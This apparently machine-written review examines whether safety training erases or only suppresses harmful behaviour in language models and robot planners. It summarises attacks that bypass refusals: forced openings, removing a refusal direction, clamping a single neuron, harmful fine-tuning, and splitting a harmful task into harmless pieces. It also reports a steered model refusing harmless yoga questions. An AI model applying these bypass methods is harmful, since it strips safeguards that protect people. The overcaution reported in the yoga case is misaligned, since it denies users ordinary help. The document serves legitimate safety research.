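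A refusal at the start of a reply is less reliable in a model fine-tuned on harmful examples. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B began with a refusal and then produced harmful content in 83 of 110 tests. This happened in 22 of the 32 cases where a refusal opening had a probability of at least 90%. A test that checks only the opening words would count all these replies as safe.

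### Training a model to refuse later

Qi and colleagues then tried to make refusal deeper. They could not repeat Llama 2's original safety training, so they fine-tuned the finished chat model on 256 harmful instructions. In half of the training cases the reply was an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's usual behaviour. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

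| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Forced opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model did only slightly worse on a test of general helpfulness, where a judge preferred its replies to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

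Training a model to refuse later in its reply is not the same as erasing the harmful behaviour. The extra training increased the divergence from the pretrained model at later positions, but making refusal words more likely there would do that even if the model had forgotten nothing. Someone who controls the logits could ban those words throughout the reply instead of only at the start. The forced openings were at most 40 tokens long, well within the 100 tokens covered by training. The retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although the attack success rate was lower in several cases.

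More recent training methods extend the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that introduces the training examples in stages. Even the standard DPO figure is well above zero, so ordinary preference training still has some effect after the first few tokens. The staged version also resisted forced openings better.

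Models also seem to recognise harmful content while they are writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply and reading the activations there. These activations separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply got longer. The model's own words gave a much weaker signal. A model that continues a harmful reply after a forced opening may therefore still recognise that the reply is harmful.

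None of these experiments used a robot planner. A planner starts a new reply at every call, so even shallow training gives it repeated chances to refuse. An attacker limited to spoken instructions would have to prevent a refusal each time.

### The refusal–affirmation logit gap

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) measure refusal at the first token by taking the highest logit among words that begin a refusal and subtracting the highest logit among words that begin an agreement. A positive gap means the model favours refusing. They measured the gap on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, for three small models before and after alignment. The last column of the table converts the gap after alignment into odds, using the softmax formula.

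| Model | Median gap before | Median gap after | Odds in favour of the refusal word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | about 4 to 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | about 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | about 2.7 million to 1 |

Alignment widened the gap on at least 97.5% of the requests in every model. Soft amplification equal to the gap would make the two words equally likely. Adding 6 to the agreeing word's logit, as in the kitchen robot example, would more than close Qwen's gap, but for Llama the odds would still be about 800 to 1 in favour of refusal.

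Two of the pretrained models already leaned slightly towards refusal. Li and Liu had put the requests in the format of a chat with an assistant, and the models may have learned from internet text that assistants sometimes refuse. In these models, alignment seems to have strengthened an existing tendency instead of creating a new one.

How well the gap predicts actual refusals depends on the model. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) reports a check on 100 prompts for each of four models. The score is the chance that a prompt the model refused had a larger gap than one it complied with, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.98, Qwen3 4B 0.91, Mistral 7B 0.80 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.66. The gap describes only the first token.

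In some model families, the effect of an agreeable opening also depends on model size. When Li and Liu added a short phrase of agreement to each request, the share of replies that complied and stayed on topic was 68.9% for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, 23.5% with 7 billion and 5.2% with 72 billion. Llama models showed no such decline, with 58.7% at 1 billion parameters and 56.0% at 70 billion. The gaps in the table come from the smallest models in each family, so they may not be typical of larger ones.

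Unit 42's *Logit-Gap Steering*, a summary from the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes more broadly that alignment makes harmful responses less likely but does not eliminate the potential for them. The gap alone cannot establish this, because it compares only "no" with "yes" and not the answers that would follow. A model that had forgotten how to carry out a request could have the same gap.

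### A direction in the activations

Depth can also mean how much of the network is involved in refusing. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. This list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction along which the activations for harmful and harmless instructions differed. Removing that direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

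The attack's success varied a good deal. On 159 harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench, removing the direction gave attack success rates of 78% to 84% for three Qwen models, which had complied with fewer than 10% of such requests before. Llama 2 resisted much better when its standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, was in place:

| Model, with the direction removed | Standard system prompt | No system prompt |
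|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Llama 2 could evidently still refuse without the direction if the prompt gave it reasons to. That counts against the idea that the direction is the whole of refusal. (It offers little protection, since anyone who can edit the model can also delete the system prompt.)

### Recognising harm and refusing

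Refusal takes at least two steps, recognising that a request is harmful and then declining it. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, argue that the single refusal direction mixes these steps. They separate it into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal, and weaken both. Their highest attack success rate was 97.88%, in tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A high success rate from weakening both does not prove that the two directions are separate. Their introduction states, as background, that alignment suppresses harmful capabilities without erasing them.

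*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the separation. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and found one direction in the models' activations that tracked whether an instruction was harmful and another that tracked whether the model would refuse it. Pushing the activations along either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone were not enough to distinguish the two directions.

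Researchers added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judged an instruction harmful therefore had to agree rather than say no. For harmless instructions, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement, and that the refusal direction mainly made it say no.

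Attacks often change only whether a model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but their internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports a similar result for three models that complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. A simple classifier could still use their activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. But the researchers trained a new classifier for each model, so the result shows that the information was still there, not that the model used it as before.

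These results show that the attacks left much of the machinery behind refusal in place. They do not show whether safety alignment erased harmful priors or only suppressed them, because a model may still recognise harm without still being able to cause it. Someone can know that a request for a nerve agent is dangerous, for example, without knowing any chemistry.

The distinction could still help with robot planners. When a planner agrees to a series of harmless-looking steps, researchers could check its activations for the harmfulness signal to see whether it failed to detect the danger or detected it and complied anyway.

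### One neuron out of two million

The smallest refusal switch so far is a single neuron, one of the units that make up a network's layers. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) tested five Qwen3 models and two Llama 3.1 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest of these models contain over two million neurons. In each model, the researchers held one neuron's activation at a fixed value while the model processed the request and generated its reply.

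On the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, this gave an average attack success rate of 91.7% when a language model judged whether replies were coherent and not refusals. The rate was 91.9% with Llama Guard 3, a later version of VulMine's judge. Removing the whole refusal direction from the same models, as Arditi and colleagues had done, gave 93.1% and 91.6% with the same two judges, respectively.

The fixed value lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and by 18.2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A second version of the attack tailored the change to each prompt and cut the average loss to 0.6 points, with almost the same success rate.

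Kazemi and colleagues pushed the neuron in the opposite direction from its normal response to harmful requests. The paper calls this suppression, but they did more than switch the neuron off. A strong push on one neuron affects everything downstream of it, much as a push along a direction in activation space does. The result shows that manipulating one neuron is enough to disable refusal, but not that refusal is located in that neuron or depends on it in normal use.

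These neurons appear to predate alignment. In the four Qwen3 models whose pretrained versions were available, the same neuron already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. In three of them, it responded to the harmful words themselves. After alignment, it responded strongly just before the reply began, where it could influence the decision to refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron responded to a question about how to murder someone but not to one about where to find a "murder" of crows.

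### What a small switch shows

Like JULI's small added network, a single neuron's setting cannot supply a recipe or a plan, so any accurate detail in the replies was already in the model.

The number of neurons that control refusal does not show how much harmful knowledge remains in a model after alignment. A single neuron could block access to everything the model learned in pretraining, or to only half of it if alignment erased the rest. As in the VulMine tests, the judges did not check whether replies were as accurate as the pretrained model's. The nearly unchanged MMLU scores don't settle the question either, because they measure ordinary knowledge.

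Many of the requests also require only ordinary abilities. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B writes a false article about a president's drug addiction once the refusal direction is removed. Any model that can write a news story can do this. Planning how a robot should break a vase likewise requires only ordinary planning skills. For such tasks, training that erased the harmful behaviour but kept the useful skill would have to remove the connection between the two, and it is not clear what that would mean.

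Kazemi and colleagues also argue that single neurons can encode harmful knowledge. In three Qwen3 models, they amplified a neuron associated with suicide, and the models brought up the subject in replies to harmless requests, such as one for a poem about the ocean. This shows that a neuron can control whether a model raises a topic, but a model can write about a topic without knowing how to do anything dangerous, so the experiment is weak evidence that harmful abilities survived alignment. The researchers call it a proof of concept and tested no other kind of harm.

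### One control, several parts

Refusal has more than one component, even though a single change can disable most of it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of requests that a model might decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They found a different direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

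Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more and more requests, including harmless ones. Only the style of refusal differed. For instance, one direction produced moral objections, and another produced reminders that the model wasn't human.

Removing the directions showed larger differences. The table gives the share of refused requests that the models stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
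|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction from all categories combined | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A direction from one category often left most refusals in place, while the combined direction removed all but 13% to 30% of them. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional parts for particular subjects and styles. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper's text describes the general safety direction as removing most refusals of dangerous requests, which seems inconsistent with the low rates in the table. A robot planner may decline a task because it is dangerous or because the robot lacks the skill, and these two kinds of refusal could depend on partly different components.

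Other studies also suggest that refusal depends on several components. Kazemi and colleagues found two more neurons in Qwen3 14B that were each enough to disable refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. Joad and colleagues cite a study by Prakash and colleagues of backup refusal features, which stay inactive until others are suppressed.

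These findings are compatible with a small switch controlling refusal. If many components feed into one decision, an attacker can ignore most of them and change the decision itself. Developers could respond by training a model to refuse without its usual refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) proposes randomly removing that direction during training, so that the model has to rebuild its refusals by other means. This would spread refusal more widely through the network, but changing the mechanism that produces harmful content is a separate aim.

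### Models that reason before answering

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. Reasoning models write out their thoughts first, so the first token of the answer can come much later. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal signal through this process in several open-weight reasoning models. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from the model's activations and applied it at each token.

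In models that often complied with harmful requests, the refusal signal rose as the model read the request, stayed high during the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and led to more refusals. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) also reports that longer reasoning weakens the refusal signal.

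Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small share of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly aligned models, so a small change can restore refusal as well as disable it. These models had kept the ability to refuse, but something in the step from reasoning to answering suppressed it.

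The classifier's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance from harmless ones, so a high score could mean that the model recognised harm without intending to refuse. Because there is evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, the high scores during reasoning might reflect recognition alone.

Developers can also train models to decide whether a request is safe before they start to reason, as *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes. The resulting models refused most harmful requests and relatively few harmless ones.

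Reasoning models differ from other models in when refusal takes hold or fails, but there is little evidence that their refusals are harder to disable by altering the model's internals. Kazemi and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode for their tests, so it is unknown whether changing one neuron would be enough to disable refusal in a model that reasons first, as many robot planners now do.

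## What would count as erasure, and how could it be tested?

To show that training has erased a behaviour, researchers need to compare the model with one that never learned it. This comparison works better for specialised knowledge, such as a fact about a poison, than for robot planners. Most of the harm robots could plan comes from combining ordinary skills, so a planner never trained on harmful plans could probably still produce one. Five kinds of test help to tell erasure from suppression. Each can miss something the model has kept, and a careless attack can make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks.

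### Three kinds of harmful prior

The survey's phrase "harmful priors" could refer to any of these:

- specialised knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent;
- a disposition to comply with harmful requests;
- the ability to combine ordinary skills in a harmful way.

An attack can restore one of these without revealing much about the others. For instance, removing the refusal direction mainly affects a model's disposition to comply.

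Most of the harmful instructions in tests of robot planners, such as breaking a vase, require no specialised knowledge. A robot that can cut fruit and locate a person already has the skills to injure someone. Developers could remove one of those skills, but the robot needs to use a knife to prepare food, and it needs to locate people to bring them a cup or keep out of their way.

### Harmful plans from harmless steps

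Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably prevent this kind of harm by checking a model's inputs and outputs one at a time. They write a harmful text *w* as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where each *e* is a harmless piece and *S* is the structure that joins the pieces. One of their examples is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. In three separate conversations, an attacker asks for an email inviting the reader to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file to a remote server. A filter that sees one conversation at a time cannot know what the attacker will build from them.

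The attacker has to know already how the pieces fit together, which often limits the attack. Someone who asks a model for single letters and spells out a secret with them has learned nothing new. With a robot, this requirement is easy to meet, since anyone can think of picking up a knife, going to a person and cutting. The robot also puts the pieces together itself, because each finished step changes the room. Glukhov and colleagues mention a version from Isaac Asimov's fiction in which several robots together poison a human, each by doing something that seems innocent.

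Even a robot with 12 skills, like the household robot that fetches a cup, has about 62 billion possible ten-step plans, before counting objects and places. A developer could therefore approve every combination in advance only in principle.

A better reply is that a planner could learn to reject certain combinations while keeping their parts. It might well learn, for example, that a knife may go to an apple but not to a hand. A planner usually receives the instruction, a description of the room and the earlier steps together, so it has far more context than the filter in the keylogger example. Glukhov and colleagues also leave aside methods that use a model's internal activations, so their argument does not rule out this kind of learning.

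Such training would make the robot safer, but an attacker could still divide the task between separate sessions or robots. It would also be suppression, however reliable, because the model has to recognise a plan to reject it and would keep the skills needed to produce it.

### A definition by comparison

If erasure means that restoring a behaviour takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch, a test needs a comparison model that never had the behaviour. Research on machine unlearning (training meant to make a model forget chosen material) uses a similar standard. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the material. Retraining a large model for comparison is usually too expensive, so researchers often work with small models and invented facts.

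Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter condition. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer completely if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after complete unlearning should not be predictably different. The condition applies only to facts that a model could not work out from its other knowledge.

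*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser definition, counting an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay fixed, even if light fine-tuning might restore some of it. That definition may be adequate for a closed model, but someone who holds a planner's weights can fine-tune it, so a test of erasure in planners also has to measure how much retraining it takes to restore the ability.

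Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, turns the comparison into a score:

position(*M*) = (*d*(*M*) − *d*(*N*)) / (*d*(*P*) − *d*(*N*))

Here *d* is the result of a test, *M* is the model being tested, *N* is a model that never learned the material, and *P* is a model that still has it. The score is 0 if *M* gets the same result as *N*, and 1 if it gets the same result as *P*.

The formula also shows why erasure is hard to define for most harmful plans. Suppose a planner writes workable plans for 80 of 100 harmful instructions before safety training, and a planner that has learned only harmless tasks does so for 78. The denominator is then 2, so one extra workable plan moves the score by 0.5. Kaleem notes that the score becomes unstable in such cases. If the two planners do perform alike, there was no separate harmful ability for safety training to erase, only a general ability to plan.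 Researchers could check this by training a planner on harmless material alone, though they would also have to filter violence out of its pretraining text.

A disposition to comply is similarly hard to test for erasure. A hundred examples were enough to make an aligned Llama 2 comply with harmful requests, but a capable model that had never complied with one might learn just as fast. Specialised knowledge is therefore the easiest of the three kinds of prior to test.

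### Three planners and a dangerous product

Suppose a kitchen cupboard holds 12 cleaning products, one of which gives off a poisonous gas when heated, and the labels don't show which. Someone asks three planners to name it, and all three refuse. The first planner never learned the answer. In the second, safety training suppressed it, and in the third, training erased it. The first and third planners differ only in their history, so an ideal test should give the same result for both.

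| Test | Never learned, or erased | Suppressed | What could hide a suppressed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Right by chance | Anywhere from above chance to far below it | Very strong suppression |
| Forced or amplified output | Right by chance | Often right | Suppression that continues past the forced words |
| Reading activations | Answer not readable | Answer often readable | Storage in a form that the reading method misses |
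| Relearning speed | As slow as for a new fact | Faster | Training that makes all fine-tuning slower |
| Retraining on other facts | No improvement | Improvement | Facts that are each hidden in a different way |

Kaleem built real models much like the never-taught and suppressed planners, using 156 invented people, each with one of 12 birth cities. The base models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The never-taught models trained without 48 of the people. The suppressed models learned about those 48 and then unlearned them, but Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning. Those layers therefore kept whatever they had encoded about the birth cities, even though the models had stopped giving the right answers.

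When Kaleem asked the models for the birth cities, their answers did not reveal the difference. The AUROC for answers to ordinary and reworded questions was between 0.51 and 0.58. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in the other, so 0.5 means that a test cannot tell the models apart.

### Sampling and forcing

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times, in case a rare answer appears. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and then calculate the expected score of the most revealing of *k* replies:

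leak@*k* = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)]

This catches leaks that would be missed if the model always picked its most probable token. But a planner that guesses among the 12 products has a 99.6% chance of naming the right one at least once in 64 attempts. A positive result is therefore evidence of suppression only if the answer appears more often than it does in a model that was never taught it. In one of the paper's examples, a model retrained without the relevant news article was asked for the number of a new bus route, and it gave the right number in the most revealing of its 64 replies.

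A negative result is even weaker evidence. In Kaleem's never-taught Qwen3 model, the correct city had an average log-probability of −11.4, or about one in 90,000. In the suppressed models the average was about −70, or roughly one in 10³⁰, so no feasible number of samples would have produced a typical correct answer.

That gap is a clue that some information remains, because a planner with no information about which product is dangerous could not single it out for an unusually low probability. Between a quarter and a third of the drop was general damage, since it also appeared for people whom no model had learned about. The rest was specific to the suppressed facts. Anyone who can read the output probabilities can look for such a gap.

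A forced opening tests whether the model can complete an answer that it would not begin. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes supplying the standard opening of an answer, so that the model only has to fill in the name. In the kitchen example, the opening could be "The product is". The planner might name the right product by guessing, so researchers would have to ask about many facts. With 48 facts and 12 options for each, guessing would produce about four right answers, so 40 would be strong evidence of suppression.

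The same goes for amplification, as long as the attacker does not raise the logit of the right product's name. If the planner names the wrong product after a forced or amplified opening, it may have lost the fact, or the suppression may also affect the name.

### Reading the activations

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model without waiting for it to appear in the output. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Kaleem tested each probe only on people whose prompts it had not seen in training, because the probe could otherwise have memorised their cities. A related method, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to show which word would score highest if the model stopped there.

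The probes and the logit lens both distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91 for the probes and 0.88 to 1.00 for the logit lens. In the suppressed models, the answer remained visible in the frozen layers and disappeared in the layers above them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such cases. It argues that what information appears in a model's output depends on the part that turns internal representations into words, while what information the model retains depends on the earlier layers, so training can change the output without erasing the retained information.

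A successful probe shows that information about the answer is present, but not that the model still uses it. A failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier could not read the answer, and Deeb and Roger point out that probes examine activations and can miss information stored in the weights. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes restoring internal features, rather than only reading them, to tell suppressed representations from deleted ones.

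### Relearning and retraining

Relearning speed is the measure closest to defining erasure by how much effort it takes to recover a fact. Researchers teach the model the fact again and count the training steps or examples it needs. Deeb and Roger note that this count means little by itself. If the kitchen planner relearns the product's name in five steps, perhaps any planner would learn it that quickly, so researchers have to give the same lessons to a planner that was never taught the name.

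If the tested planner learns the fact much faster than the never-taught one, something useful has survived, though not necessarily the whole fact. Kaleem suggests that the weights may still be close to a setting that produces the answer. If the tested planner learns just as slowly, the fact may be gone, or developers may have used a method designed to make fine-tuning difficult.

Deeb and Roger split the facts that a model is supposed to have lost into two sets, *T* and *V*, chosen so that knowing one set does not help in guessing the other. They retrain the model on *T* and test it on *V*. If accuracy on *V* rises, the retraining has probably undone a general suppression of these facts, because it did not supply the answers. Their recovery rate is the model's accuracy on *V* after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on *V* after the same retraining.

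They checked the method on invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on *V* after training on *T*, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They then trained a model to hide the birthdays. They froze the upper half of its layers while it learned them, then froze the lower half while it unlearned some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

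The researchers would retrain the kitchen planner on other dangerous products and then ask it about this one. If it clearly improved and a never-taught planner did not, that would be the best evidence of suppression that any of the five tests can give. A lack of improvement would not prove erasure, because Deeb and Roger expect the test to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network. A similar test by Kaleem, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.80, separated suppressed from never-taught models less clearly than the probes did. That test and the probes gave opposite results on some real unlearning methods, so a negative result from only one of them is not enough to show erasure.

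The test also requires independent facts, which limits its use for robots. Deeb and Roger write that the test does not cover abilities such as coding, because training on some tasks helps with others. A planner trained to break vases would presumably get better at breaking mirrors whether or not it had ever learned to break them.

### When the attack supplies the content

A test can add information to the model it is meant to examine. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information an optimised prompt could carry. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. The attack examined in the paper got about 55% of 1,300 four-option questions right. Encoding that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could have contained all the correct answers the model gave.

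This is only an upper limit. The attackers tuned the prompt on fewer than ten questions, so the prompt is unlikely to have contained the answers to the other 1,290. Feng and colleagues' control experiment is more convincing. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions, used it to tune a prompt, and gave that prompt to the original model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prompt injected knowledge, though it may instead have helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, the improvement was not a sign of failed unlearning, because no unlearning had been applied to the model.

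Fine-tuning can mislead in the same way. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which predates the test material, on questions about invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions it had not seen, apparently because the material contains patterns that help with guessing. For a planner, the content of a harmful plan might come from worked examples in the prompt, from a second model that adjusts the logits, or from a suffix that names the harmful act. Running the same attack on a planner that was never taught the harmful behaviour would show how much of the result the attack can produce by itself.

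### When the judge accepts an empty reply

Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic judges with people's ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 too high on average. Their own method was only 0.01 too high. It asks a language model to rate how specific and how convincing each reply is, and combines the ratings as follows:

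score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful scores 0, the same as a refusal. This kind of judge would probably have rejected VulMine's instructions for a backflip. A judge that accepts useless replies makes an erased ability look like a suppressed one.

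### When the attack makes the model worse

The opposite error occurs when an attack damages the model's competence so that an ability it still has looks erased. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model that does not refuse harmful requests, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss using questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about maths or biology, attacked them, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original models:

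jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

One version of the experiment only added an instruction to refuse. This left the weights unchanged, so the model's maths ability was suppressed, not erased. Yet among replies that were not refusals, PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, cut accuracy on school-level maths problems by up to 91%. That would take the 70-billion-parameter model from 93.9% correct to about 8%. Countermanding the instruction did not reduce accuracy, and fine-tuning the model to answer again reduced it very little. A test that used only PAIR could therefore have mistaken suppression for erasure.

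Recent models seem to lose less performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and found an average performance loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, which is closer to a planner's work, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

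Changing a planner's logits could similarly make it worse at harmless tasks. If its success on those tasks fell from 90 in 100 to 35, then 30 workable harmful plans in 100 would not be evidence that safety training had erased anything.

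## Has any training been shown to erase harmful behaviour?

Some training has come close, but only in small text models built for the experiment. Researchers made a model unlearn a skill and then trained a new network to copy its outputs. In the best cases, the new network relearned the skill about as slowly as a network that had never had it. There is much less evidence that ordinary safety training erases harmful behaviour. When researchers disabled refusals in several aligned models, the models' replies were about as harmful as before alignment. Alignment does seem to change how a model produces harmful replies, though, as well as how often.

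### Toxic language in GPT-2

In an early study of a model's internals, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a form of preference training, to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. Toxicity here meant swearing and insults, not help with crimes.

Each layer of the model contains a block that adds vectors to the activations passing through it:

MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ σ(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

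Here *x* is the incoming list of activations and each *k*ᵢ is a pattern. The function σ uses the match between *x* and *k*ᵢ to set how much of the vector *v*ᵢ the block adds. Some of these vectors raise the logits of particular words. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's activations, then found the 128 vectors most similar to the classifier's direction. Several of them raised the logits of swear words or insults.

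DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. It hardly changed the weights, and the toxic vectors remained practically intact. Many small changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic patterns less closely, and the blocks therefore added less of the toxic vectors.

The researchers multiplied seven of the patterns by ten to undo the training. Toxicity rose to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text just as well as before. This change could not have taught the model new words, so the toxic vocabulary must have survived DPO.

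The close match between 0.458 and 0.453 doesn't prove that the multiplication restored the model's old behaviour. The same multiplication might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic, in which case part of the rise was new toxicity rather than restored toxicity. The scores are also averages, so they could match even if the model's replies differed from its old ones.

Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty for moving away from the original model kept the weights almost unchanged. If so, the training objective rewards bypassing the toxic vectors, because the model then stops producing toxic replies while changing as little else as possible.

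### The same refusals after different histories

A model's refusals can look the same whatever it learned before safety training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence, including *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2025), that traces of training can persist after a model's behaviour has been restored. They tested this with pairs of models that differed only in their training history.

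They started with pretrained Qwen1.5 models in three sizes. They gave one copy of each model only safety training, on 1,000 prompts with safe replies. They trained the other copy on harmful replies to the same prompts, then gave it the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, so they could not have been distinguished by an ordinary test.

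The researchers then trained both copies on harmful replies and measured how much their compliance rose. The table shows how much more it rose, in percentage points, in the copy with earlier harmful training.

| Model size | After 200 examples | After 400 | After 600 | After 800 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 billion | 12.1 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
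| 7 billion | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

If safety training had erased the first harmful lesson, the gap between the two copies would have been close to zero, apart from chance. A consistent gap, even one of only 4 to 7 points as in the smallest model with up to 800 examples, means that something from that lesson survived in a model that refused almost everything.

Earlier harmful training still explains only a small part of the rise in compliance. After 200 harmful examples, the smallest model without that earlier training went from 0.2% compliance to 18.5%, while its counterpart with it went from 0.4% to 25.4%. Nearly three quarters of the counterpart's rise would therefore have happened anyway. There were only three training runs at each size, and the results varied between runs by several points, so the 2.7-point gap after 1,000 examples could easily be chance.

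Both copies had the same pretraining, so the one that went straight to safety training had also learned something harmful. The gap between them measures the remaining effect of 1,000 extra examples. It doesn't show what safety training did to the much larger harmful prior from pretraining.

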